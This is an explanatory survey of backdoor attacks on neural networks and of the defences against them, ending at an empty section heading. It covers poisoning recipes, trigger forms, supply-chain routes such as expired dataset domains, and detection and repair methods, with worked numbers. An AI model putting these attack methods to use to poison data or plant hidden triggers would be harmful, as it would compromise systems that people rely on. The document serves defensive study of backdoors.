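# Defences against neural network backdoors, compared with robustness from logical rules

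## How a backdoor gets into a neural network, and what a defender can see

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. The network works normally unless an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. For example, a car's camera system might read ordinary road signs correctly but read a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

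Defenders can look for altered examples in the training data, try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network, judge from the network's weights whether it has a backdoor, screen inputs as they arrive, or repair the network by removing parts and retraining the rest. Some researchers try to prove limits on what an attacker can achieve. Others build logical rules about the subject matter into the classifier and hope that the rules will block answers that make no sense. How well these defences work depends largely on the form of the trigger and on what the defender has access to.

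Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a grid of numbers, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and outputs the class with the highest score. The network computes these scores using layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result, called its activation. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many labelled examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Nobody specifies what any single neuron should respond to. The activations in the late layers form a compressed description of the input, called the network's internal representation, which many defences examine.

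### The definition

Write f for the trained classifier, x for an ordinary input and y for its correct label. Let T be the operation that adds the trigger, and t the target label, meaning the output the attacker wants for triggered inputs. In a backdoored network, two things hold for nearly all inputs:

f(x) = y

f(T(x)) = t

Correct answers on clean inputs keep the network in use, since a user who tests it on ordinary data finds nothing wrong. The attacker usually obtains both behaviours through a poisoned training set. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe this as a set of benign examples merged with a set of examples that contain the trigger. Ordinary training on the merged set then minimises

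(sum of L(f(x), y) over the benign examples) + (sum of L(f(T(x)), t) over the poisoned examples)

where L is the loss. The weights that make this total small are weights that do both jobs. The training algorithm itself needs no change, which is why an honest person can train a backdoored network without knowing it.

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker creates in a network. An adversarial example is a small change to an input that exploits a weakness already present in an honestly trained network to make the network err. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the United States intelligence research programme TrojAI, that a patch which causes strong misclassification could be evidence of either.

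### BadNets

Later work treats the demonstration by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) in *BadNets* as the standard case. They imagined a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and sends the design and training data to an outside company, which returns the weights. The user checks accuracy on a validation set that the company has never had, and accepts the network if accuracy is high enough. The question is whether a dishonest company could pass that check and still control the network.

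A backdoor could be built from two networks side by side, one that classifies the input and one that only checks for the trigger, with a last layer that lets the second override the first. The user has fixed the design, so the attacker cannot add the second network. But large networks have spare capacity, and a single network of the user's design can be trained to do both jobs.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give triggered digits the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

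Their traffic-sign experiment is closer to a real threat. They used 8,612 images of American roads, with signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). The triggers were three stickers about the size of a Post-it note, and they trained a separate network for each. To the training data they added copies of images with the sticker drawn on the stop signs and the label changed to "speed limit".

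| Sticker used as trigger | Clean accuracy | Stop signs read as speed limits when triggered |
|---|---|---|
| None (honestly trained network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the attack can work with a physical trigger, but it is little evidence of how often it would work on the road.

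With the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, but overall accuracy was 87.1%, high enough to pass easily. A careful user who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop, though the drop alone would not have shown that the network had a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer (the last layer that picks out visual features) that became active only when the sticker was present. Several later defences rely on the assumption that backdoors generally leave a similar trace.

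The backdoor also survived transfer learning on clean data. In transfer learning, a common practice, developers take a finished network and retrain only its last layers for a related task. When the researchers did this with clean images of Swedish traffic signs, the retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from one without the backdoor. With the sticker present, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the network without the backdoor. Strengthening the backdoor lowered accuracy with the sticker to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images to 68.3%.

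### One attack in numbers

Suppose a training set holds 50,000 images in ten equal classes, and the attacker wants the network to classify any image containing the trigger as "airplane". The attacker picks 500 images from the other nine classes, adds the trigger to each and changes its label to "airplane". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker has altered, is then 1%.

The poisoning rate is higher within the target class. Of the 5,500 images now labelled "airplane", 500 are poisoned, or about 9%. This matters to a defender who examines the data one class at a time. The overall rate also differs slightly between papers. If the attacker adds 500 altered copies and leaves the originals in place, as in BadNets, the set grows to 50,500 images and the rate is 0.99%.

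Two measurements describe the trained network. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the network classifies correctly. If it gets 9,400 of 10,000 test images right, its clean accuracy is 94%. The attacker wants this to match the accuracy of an honestly trained network. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the output the attacker wants. If that output is "airplane", a researcher excludes the 1,000 test images that are airplanes, adds the trigger to the other 9,000 and counts how many the network classifies as "airplane". If the count is 8,820, the ASR is 98%.

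Guo and colleagues leave out the true airplanes in this way. A more recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), averages over the whole test distribution, so a perfect network with no backdoor would score 10% simply for recognising airplanes. Even with the true airplanes left out, a network with no backdoor that errs on 6% of images would score slightly above zero, because it would misclassify some of the other images as airplanes. An ASR of 1% after a repair may therefore mean that the backdoor is gone. Low figures from different papers are directly comparable only if the researchers used the same count.

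A backdoor attack can succeed when only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. Gu and colleagues reported success on MNIST with triggered images making up 10% of the training set. In the same year, Chen and colleagues attacked face recognition and needed to poison only about one example in 10,000 for an ASR above 90%, according to a summary by Guo and colleagues. That proportion would be five images in the 50,000-image set.

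### Forms of trigger

The definition puts no limits on T. The sticker in BadNets is the simplest form, a fixed patch that always overwrites the same small group of pixels. Chen and colleagues used a blended pattern, mixing a second picture faintly into the original so that both remained partly visible. Their pattern was a pair of black-framed glasses, which also helps an attacker because a person can wear a real pair.

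Other triggers alter the whole image, so there is no patch to find. WaNet, an attack by Nguyen and Tran (2021), applies a fixed, smooth distortion that shifts the existing pixels very slightly, which people are bad at noticing. Guo and colleagues report an ASR close to 100% on four image collections, with no loss of clean accuracy. Any image can also be broken down into waves, from broad gradients of light to fine grain, and Reese and colleagues describe a low-frequency attack that adjusts the broad waves by amounts a viewer can hardly perceive. Refool, by Liu and colleagues (2020), imitates a reflection, as in a photograph taken through a window. Someone who noticed the reflection in the data would have no particular reason to worry about it.

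Each of these attacks applies one rule to every image. In the Input-Aware Dynamic attack, also by Nguyen and Tran (2020), a second network generates a different pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image does not work on another. Abbasi and colleagues single out such input-specific triggers as difficult for many classical defences, since those defences look for one reusable pattern.

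A trigger can also be an ordinary object. Wenger and colleagues (2021) tested objects such as sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts. According to Abbasi and colleagues, these triggers worked well under many conditions but were sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. In what Reese and colleagues call a semantic backdoor, the trigger is something already in some of the photographs, such as a red car, so the attacker only needs to change the labels of a few images that contain it.

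In text, the obvious trigger is a word or phrase. Guo and colleagues mention early attacks that used odd tokens or the name "James Bond", which a reader can spot, and later ones that used particular synonyms and sentence structures. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of backdoor attacks and defences*, also list a style-transfer attack by Qi and colleagues (2021), which rewrites a text in another style so that the trigger is the style of the whole passage rather than any single word.

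### Labels and aims

In the airplane example, the attacker changed the labels of the altered images. This is called dirty-label poisoning. Its weakness is that a person who opens the files will find a frog labelled "airplane". Guo and colleagues point out that attackers who rely on it usually assume that nobody is checking the data, or keep the number of altered examples very small.

Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that really are airplanes, so an inspector who compares pictures with labels finds no mistakes. However, the network can learn to recognise these images by their wings, like any others, without relying on the trigger. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues describe, stamping a trigger on correctly labelled images did not work at all on its own. The attack succeeded only once the researchers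 had also weakened the features that normally identify the class. It then reached an ASR of 80% with 1.5% of the target class poisoned, which would be 75 images in the example above.

An early attempt by Alberti and colleagues (2018) put the trigger on every training image of the target class. The network learned the trigger very well, but stopped recognising members of that class that lacked it. The attack worked, but any test of accuracy on clean images would have exposed it.

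Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack forces one chosen output, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. Gu and colleagues tested an untargeted attack on traffic signs by giving the altered images random wrong labels, and accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%. An honestly trained network scored 82.0% on the same stickered signs and 90.0% on clean ones, so the sticker alone lowers accuracy by about eight points because it covers part of the sign. An untargeted ASR is therefore hard to interpret without an honestly trained network as a control.

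The target label can differ between inputs. In one MNIST experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a network to label each triggered digit as the next one up, and it did so on more than 99% of triggered images. Other backdoors are source-specific, meaning the trigger works only on inputs from one class. Both kinds cause problems for defences built on the assumption that a single trigger pulls every class towards a single label.

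### Three ways in, and what each leaves the defender

The attacker may supply data. Developers collect more images and text from the open web than anyone can read through, and an attacker can leave poisoned examples where a collector will find them. Reese and colleagues describe a weakness that Will Pearce presented at a security conference in 2023. Some large datasets are lists of links, some of the web domains behind those links expire, and whoever buys a domain controls what later downloaders receive from it. Here the defender trains the network and has nearly everything, including the poisoned examples, the weights and the training procedure, but doesn't know which examples are bad. The defender must therefore get a clean set, a small collection of trusted examples, from another source.

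In the BadNets scenario, the user outsources training. The user may still own the original training data, but inspecting it won't reveal poison that the trainer added to the data used for training. The trainer can also change the training procedure or set weights by hand. The user has the returned weights and a validation set, which can serve as a clean set.

A user who downloads a model may have only its weights, and perhaps some public test data. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular model repository, which hosted 39 models. They found 22 model entries with no checksum, the short code that lets a user confirm that a file is unaltered. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match the file, and none of its 24 comments mentioned this. The researchers suspected a clerical error, but tampering would have produced the same mismatch. Reese and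 colleagues report that the security company Wiz more recently found flaws in the Hugging Face platform that gave Wiz's researchers unauthorised access to public and private models.

An attacker with direct access to a model can edit its weights or build the backdoor into its architecture, so there may be no poisoned data to find. The TrojAI programme focused on finished models because organisations often acquire models from others and know little or nothing about how they were trained.

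Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and that TrojAI detectors run on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. People have uploaded models that carry ordinary malicious code, but that is a different problem. Reese and colleagues warn against taking comfort from the lack of findings, which is reasonable because imperfect detectors would miss the best-hidden backdoors.

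The defender may be a customer who uses the model through an online service and can only send inputs and read outputs. Researchers call this black-box access, and they call access to the weights and activations white-box access. The амount of clean data the defender has also matters. Among the early methods that Guo and colleagues review, one detector of triggered inputs works with 100 trusted images, while the first attempt to repair a network by retraining used a clean set about a fifth the size of MNIST. A defender with that much trusted data might reasonably consider training a new network instead.

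These differences decide which defences are open to whom.

| Defence family | What the defender must hold |
|---|---|
| Finding poisoned training examples | The data actually used for training, and usually the activations of a network trained on it |
| Trigger inversion (searching for an input change that produces a suspected target label) | Usually the weights and a clean set; some methods need only queries in place of the weights |
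| Weight analysis | The weights, and preferably a collection of similar networks for comparison |
| Screening inputs during use | The incoming inputs and at least query access; often a clean set, sometimes the weights |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | The weights and a clean set |
| Certificates (proofs that a prediction cannot change under a limited attack) | Usually control over training, or over how the system turns an input into a prediction |
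| Logical rules | Control over the classifier's design, suitable rules, and often trusted information that the attacker cannot change |

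## Finding poisoned examples in the training data

A defender who has the training data can try to remove the poisoned examples and retrain on the rest. Most methods train a temporary network on the suspect data, let it learn any backdoor, and then use it to find the poisoned examples.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a backdoored network gives the same answer for two different reasons. In the airplane example, it recognises the real airplanes by their appearance and the poisoned images by the trigger, so the two groups should produce different activations.

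The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. The defender then groups the examples by label and compresses each one's activations to ten numbers, because near and far examples are hard to distinguish by distance when the lists of numbers are very long. Within each label, an algorithm called k-means divides the examples into two clusters. It places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

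K-means produces two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The quickest test is to compare their sizes. In the airplane class, the poisoned images should form a cluster with about 9% of the total, while a clean class usually splits more evenly.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits, American traffic signs and film reviews. With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%. For the reviews, they added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. Clustering found every poisoned review when these made up 10% of the negative class, and every poisoned traffic sign at rates of 15% and 33%. The method still worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class,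 which gave that class natural subgroups that k-means might have picked out instead.

The size test is less reliable than the clustering. When 30% of the warning-sign class was poisoned, the clusters held 29% and 71% of the images. Clean images of the digit 4 split 30% to 70%, so a defender could not have distinguished the two cases by size. Chen and colleagues preferred a slower test, in which the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to label the images left out. The new network assigned 99% of the poisoned warning signs to their original classes, and clean images mostly kept their labels.

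### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of clusters. A small group of points off to one side of a cloud stretches the cloud in that direction, so finding the direction in which the cloud is longest may reveal the group.

Take all the examples with one label, and let R(x) be the list of numbers, or features, that a late layer of the network computes for example x. The method has four steps:

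1. Compute the average m of the features and subtract it from each example's features. This is called centring.
2. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which the centred points are most spread out. If the points are the rows of a matrix, v is its top right singular vector.
3. Give each example the score ((R(x) − m) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, then train a new network on the rest.

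Suppose a class has six images and the network computes only two features. Images A to E are clean and F is poisoned. The average is (3, 3), and the points are most spread out along the diagonal, so v = (0.71, 0.71).

| Image | Features | After centring | Projection on v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (−2, 0) | −1.41 | 2 |
| B | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | −1.41 | 2 |
| C | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | −1.41 | 2 |
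| D | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | 4.5 |
| E | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 4.5 |
| F (poisoned) | (9, 9) | (6, 6) | 8.49 | 72 |

F has by far the highest score. If the trigger had a weaker effect on the network, F might lie at (3, 3) instead. The average would then be (2, 2), and the variation among the clean images would be the largest, so v would change to (0.71, −0.71). A and B would score 2, D and E would score 0.5, and C and F would score 0, so the method would remove clean images and keep the poisoned one.

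Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of the class, σ² the largest variance of either group in any direction, and d the distance between the two groups' averages. If d² ≥ 6σ²/ε, then some cut-off along v misplaces less than a fraction ε of each group. The condition requires d to be at least about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ when 1% is. Although the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and the researchers did not try to find the best constants, it shows why rare poison is harder to find.

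They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten equal classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, each marked with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. Most of the networks trained on this data had an ASR of about 90% or more. One round of removal usually left few or no poisoned images, and after retraining, ASR in the main results was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. In the worst of these runs, the trigger was a single grey pixel, the network had learned the backdoor only partly (an ASR of 74.2%), and 57 of the 250 poisoned images survived. Even so, retraining reduced ASR to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the clean network.

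The defender must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. Because the target label is unknown, the algorithm removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, it removes 3,750 images in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Clean accuracy still stayed between 92% and 93%.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the spectral signature method to models of computer code. On these models, every attack tested could reach an attack success rate of 100%, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

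### Anti-backdoor learning

Poisoned examples may also stand out during training. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the loss on poisoned and clean examples separately. The loss on poisoned examples fell much faster in all nine cases, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). A trigger that always goes with the same label is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a real class.

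Anti-backdoor learning has two stages because deleting the examples the network learns first isn't enough to prevent a backdoor. Some poisoned examples have a high loss, many clean ones have a low loss later in training, and a few attacks still succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples left.

For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the training algorithm reverses direction on any example whose loss falls below 0.5, which pushes the loss back up. Clean examples tend to stay near this threshold, while poisoned ones fall through it because the network learns them so quickly. The defender then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining epochs, training minimises

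(average loss on the other examples) − (average loss on the isolated examples)

The minus sign makes the network unlearn the isolated examples. In this experiment, the isolated 1% contains 500 images, but the attacker poisoned 5,000, so at least 4,500 poisoned images remain in ordinary training. The method can still work because all the poisoned images depend on the same link between trigger and target label, so breaking it for a few breaks it for the rest.

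Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. Average ASR was 7.3% on a set of German traffic signs and 6.0% on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The method did worst on an attack that uses a combination of ordinary features as its trigger, with an ASR of 29.8% on CIFAR-10. Blended patterns were also harder to defend against, with an ASR of 24.6% on the traffic signs. Li and colleagues suspect that these patterns resemble natural features of clean images.

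Isolating 1% of the examples was surprisingly effective. With half of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate was 5.0% for the BadNets patch and 27.3% for the blended pattern. At 70%, the method failed against the blended pattern, but Li and colleagues point out that such data shouldn't be used for training anyway.

### When poisoned examples do not stand apart

All three methods assume that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in some way that is observable in the network. Anti-backdoor learning assumes that the network learns them at different speeds. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in the network's internal representation.

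Latent separability holds well for simple triggers. Abbasi and colleagues consider both kinds of filter effective against many dirty-label attacks that use patches. When Li and colleagues compared ways of isolating the most suspicious 1% of CIFAR-10, activation clustering and spectral signatures worked well against two attacks but poorly against four others, whose triggers were more complex or covered the whole image. Guo and colleagues note that very subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel, can also leave poisoned and clean examples poorly separated. Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker who knows about these defences can make poisoned examples blend in with clean ones.

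Detecting poisoned examples by how quickly the network learns them can also fail. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, retested anti-backdoor learning with larger networks. The defence left an ASR of 55.8% against the WaNet distortion on CIFAR-10. It had no effect against a blended pattern on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where ASR stayed at 99.99%.

Their own method, HARVEY, also uses fast learning, but to train a network that is as good as possible at the backdoor and bad at everything else. An ordinary network first ranks all the examples by how well it has learned them, and the top half becomes the suspect set. A new network then trains on the suspects and unlearns the others. An example counts as poisoned if this network gives its label a probability above one half, and the best-learned half of those examples becomes the next suspect set. After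 about ten rounds, the network recognises little apart from the trigger and the target class. By then it also flags many clean images of the target class, so the defender uses the network from the first round to recover them before training the final model.

HARVEY needs no clean set. It kept ASR below 2% on CIFAR-10 and below 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet across six attacks, with clean accuracy close to that of an undefended network. With the larger network on CIFAR-10, about a third of the examples it discarded were clean. Most of these tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, which gives the first round many poisoned examples to use, so they are weaker evidence of how HARVEY would perform against an attacker who alters only 1% of the examples.

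*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does test low poisoning rates, but its method needs about 30 clean images per class. Clean images of one class vary a great deal, which can hide the effect of a trigger, as it did when F moved to (3, 3). SCR tries to subtract this variation first. For each training image, it finds the weighted average of the clean images in the same class whose features come closest to that image's own. The difference between the two, called the residual, is what the clean images cannot account for.

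An image may have a large residual only because it is an unusual photograph, so SCR looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share. If the shift in one class is far larger than in the others, SCR scores that class's images by how far their residuals extend in the direction of the shift. It sets the cut-off by scoring the clean images in the same way.

| Dataset | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
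|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (12 attacks) | 99.7% | 1.96% |
| CIFAR-100 (9 attacks) | 99.9% | 0.43% |
| Tiny ImageNet (9 attacks) | 99.8% | 0.23% |

The twelve attacks include the one that Qi and colleagues designed to break latent separability. At a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, SCR found 98.6% of this attack's poisoned examples. Of the eight rival detectors, one found 40.8%, another found none, and a third found 97.0% with far fewer false alarms than SCR. Removing the examples SCR flagged and retraining reduced average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 0.54%. Removing the same number of images from each class at random left it at 93.6%, so the smaller dataset does not explain the improvement.

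When 1% of the data is poisoned, a false-alarm rate of 1.96% means discarding about 970 clean images along with 500 poisoned ones. SCR also depends on the attacker having a single target label. When Yang and colleagues left out the comparison between classes, the method wrongly flagged 47% to 63% of clean examples. An attack that shifted many classes at once could make that comparison useless, a case they leave to future work.

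### Backdoors and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that every detector must make an assumption of this kind. Many detectors treat poisoned examples as outliers and borrow tools from robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions from partly corrupted data. Statisticians can prove that these tools work by assuming something about the honest data, such as that it roughly follows a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

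To show what follows from this, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. This is a backdoor by the usual definition, yet a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph. If the cats had really been wearing hats, the dataset could have been identical. A detector that has only the data must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

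A model can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors even when nobody has poisoned its training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes an ImageNet classifier towards "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes "deer" more likely. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that activation clustering could not separate inputs exploiting such natural weaknesses from clean ones.

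The argument applies most strongly to clean-label attacks with natural-looking triggers, because dirty-label attacks leave visibly wrong labels. A defender may also have information from outside the dataset, such as a clean set or a record of who supplied each example. Using a clean set means assuming that it really is clean and represents each class fairly, but the defender may be able to check this.

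Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything an image either has or lacks, such as ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the network's average output on images with the feature when exactly k of its training examples have that feature, where a higher output means more confidence in the image's label. The feature's strength is

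s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. The reasoning is that a backdoor does nothing when no training example contains the trigger and works well when all the poisoned examples are present, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger still, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the trigger first.

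To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much including each training example raises the output on every other example. Poisoned examples should raise the output on one another a great deal, so the detector searches for the group in which this effect is strongest. An exact search would take too long, so the researchers ran many approximate searches, scored each example by how often it appeared in the groups found, and usually removed the 10% with the highest scores.

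The assumption held in seven of eight experiments. In the other, with 5% of the data poisoned, half of the training set already contained so much poison that adding more had no effect, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% solved the problem. But the researchers knew which examples were poisoned and could see what had gone wrong, whereas a real defender would have to choose the subset size without that knowledge.

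The next table shows the share of triggered images that the retrained network classified correctly in four of the experiments, so higher is better. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier method that assumes poisoned examples do not help a network classify clean ones.

| Attack and share poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Khaddaj and colleagues |
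|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label without adversarial changes, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

In Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, activation clustering had almost no effect on the dirty-label attacks, and spectral signatures did far worse than in Tran and colleagues' own experiments. The gap may come partly from the set-up, since Khaddaj and colleagues used different networks and wrote their own version of the spectral method, but a defence that works in one set-up may still do worse in another.

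The new detector was the only one of these four to work in all eight experiments, although removing so much data lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In six of the experiments, inverse self-paced learning did slightly better on triggered images and lost less clean accuracy, and it does not require training 100,000 networks as the new detector does. The new detector had a clear advantage mainly in the last row of the table, where the poisoned images helped the network recognise their class, contrary to what inverse self-paced learning assumes.

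## Reconstructing the trigger from the trained model

A person who downloads a trained network has no training data to filter, but they can search for a change to the input that would activate a backdoor. This search is called trigger inversion. For each label, an optimisation algorithm looks for a single change that makes the network give that label to every image in the clean set. Because the search covers every label, the defender does not need to know which one the attacker chose.

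Pasting a picture of an airplane over the whole of every image would make even a network without a backdoor label them all "airplane". A change that leads to one label for every image is therefore not enough to show a backdoor, so *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compares how large the change has to be for each label. If a small sticker makes the network give the target label to images of every class, the smallest change that leads to that label can be no larger than the sticker. Changes that lead to other labels should be much larger, because they must overcome the real differences between classes.

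### How Neural Cleanse searches

Neural Cleanse describes a change with a mask m and a pattern d. The pattern holds a colour for each pixel, and the mask holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly that colour replaces the original. The changed image is

(1 − m)x + md

Where the mask value m is 0, the pixel keeps its colour, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it completely. At a mask value of 0.5, a pixel of brightness 0.2 and a pattern of brightness 1 combine to give 0.6. Ordinary patch attacks use only 0 and 1, but the values in between let the algorithm adjust the mask gradually. Words cannot be adjusted gradually, so recovering a trigger phrase from a language model needs a different search method.

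For a suspected target label t, the algorithm chooses m and d to minimise

(average of L(f((1 − m)x + md), t) over the clean images) + λ|m|

Here |m|, the sum of all the mask values, measures the size of the mask. The first term is small when the network gives the label t to the changed images, and the second is small when the mask is small. The number λ sets the balance between them. The algorithm keeps adjusting λ so that more than 99% of the clean images receive the label t once changed, then records the size of the mask and moves on to the next label.

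### The outlier test

Suppose a network has ten labels, and the search produces masks of size 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65 and 12. The last one looks suspicious, and the test measures how unusual it is.

1. The median size is 60.5, halfway between the two middle values.
2. The small mask is 48.5 away from the median, and the others are between 0.5 and 4.5 away. The median of these ten distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5.
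3. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4826 gives about 3.71. This factor makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve.
4. Dividing 48.5 by 3.71 gives the small mask an anomaly index of about 13.1.

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2. The mask of size 57 has an index of only 0.9, so Neural Cleanse does not flag its label.

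The median matters because an outlier can distort the mean and standard deviation. The mask of size 12 lowers the mean to 56.1 and raises the standard deviation to 14.9, so it is only about three standard deviations below the mean.

### What the search found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They built four by stamping a white square, covering about 1% of the image, on 10% to 20% of the training images. Another research team had made the other two, both for face recognition, by modifying a trained network using triggers designed to excite particular neurons. All six backdoors had an ASR of at least 97%.

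Every backdoored network had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean networks were all below 2. The search also identified the correct target label each time, but it wrongly flagged 23 other labels in the YouTube network and one in the face network with the square trigger.

| Network | Labels | Size of attacker's trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
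| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, neuron-targeting attack with a square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, neuron-targeting attack with a watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the white square and looked roughly like it. In the last two, it was somewhere else and less than a sixth of the size. The search finds the smallest change that sets off the backdoor, which may not be the change the attacker intended. Even so, every recovered trigger had an ASR above 97.5%.

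The difference matters if a defender uses the recovered trigger to decide which neurons to remove. In the face network with the square trigger, the researchers removed 30% of the neurons in a late layer, starting with those that responded most strongly to the recovered trigger. The attack success rate of the recovered trigger fell to 10.1%, but that of the attacker's trigger was still 87.3%, so a defender who tested only the recovered trigger would have thought the repair had largely worked.

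### Retraining on the recovered trigger

Retraining worked better. Wang and colleagues took a clean sample equal to 10% of the original training data, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of those images while keeping their correct labels, and trained each network on the sample for one epoch. This trains the network to classify a stop sign with the trigger as a stop sign. For PubFig, which has few images, they used the whole training set.

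They also retrained the networks on clean images alone to check that the trigger made a difference. The table shows the ASR of the attacker's own trigger.

| Network | ASR before | ASR after retraining with recovered trigger | ASR after retraining on clean images only | Clean accuracy before and after using recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 98.5%, 97.7% |
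| German traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 96.5%, 92.9% |
| YouTube faces | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% | 97.5%, 97.9% |
| PubFig faces | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 95.7%, 97.4% |
| Faces, square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 70.8%, 79.2% |
| Faces, watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4%, 78.8% |

Retraining on clean images barely weakened the backdoor in the four networks with poisoned training data, so removing it required the recovered trigger. For the two neuron-targeting attacks, retraining on clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor's effect. Those attacks had also lowered accuracy on clean images, and retraining restored it.

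The repair needs much more trusted data than detection does. Wang and colleagues could still detect all six backdoors with half of the test images, but someone who downloads a network may have far less than a tenth of its training set. Repairs that do not depend on recovering a trigger also need data.

If an attacker plants several triggers for one label, a single search finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers in a traffic-sign network, each a white square in a different position, all with the same target label. The first round of search and retraining removed one trigger, but after three rounds, all nine had an attack success rate below 5%.

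### Where the assumptions fail

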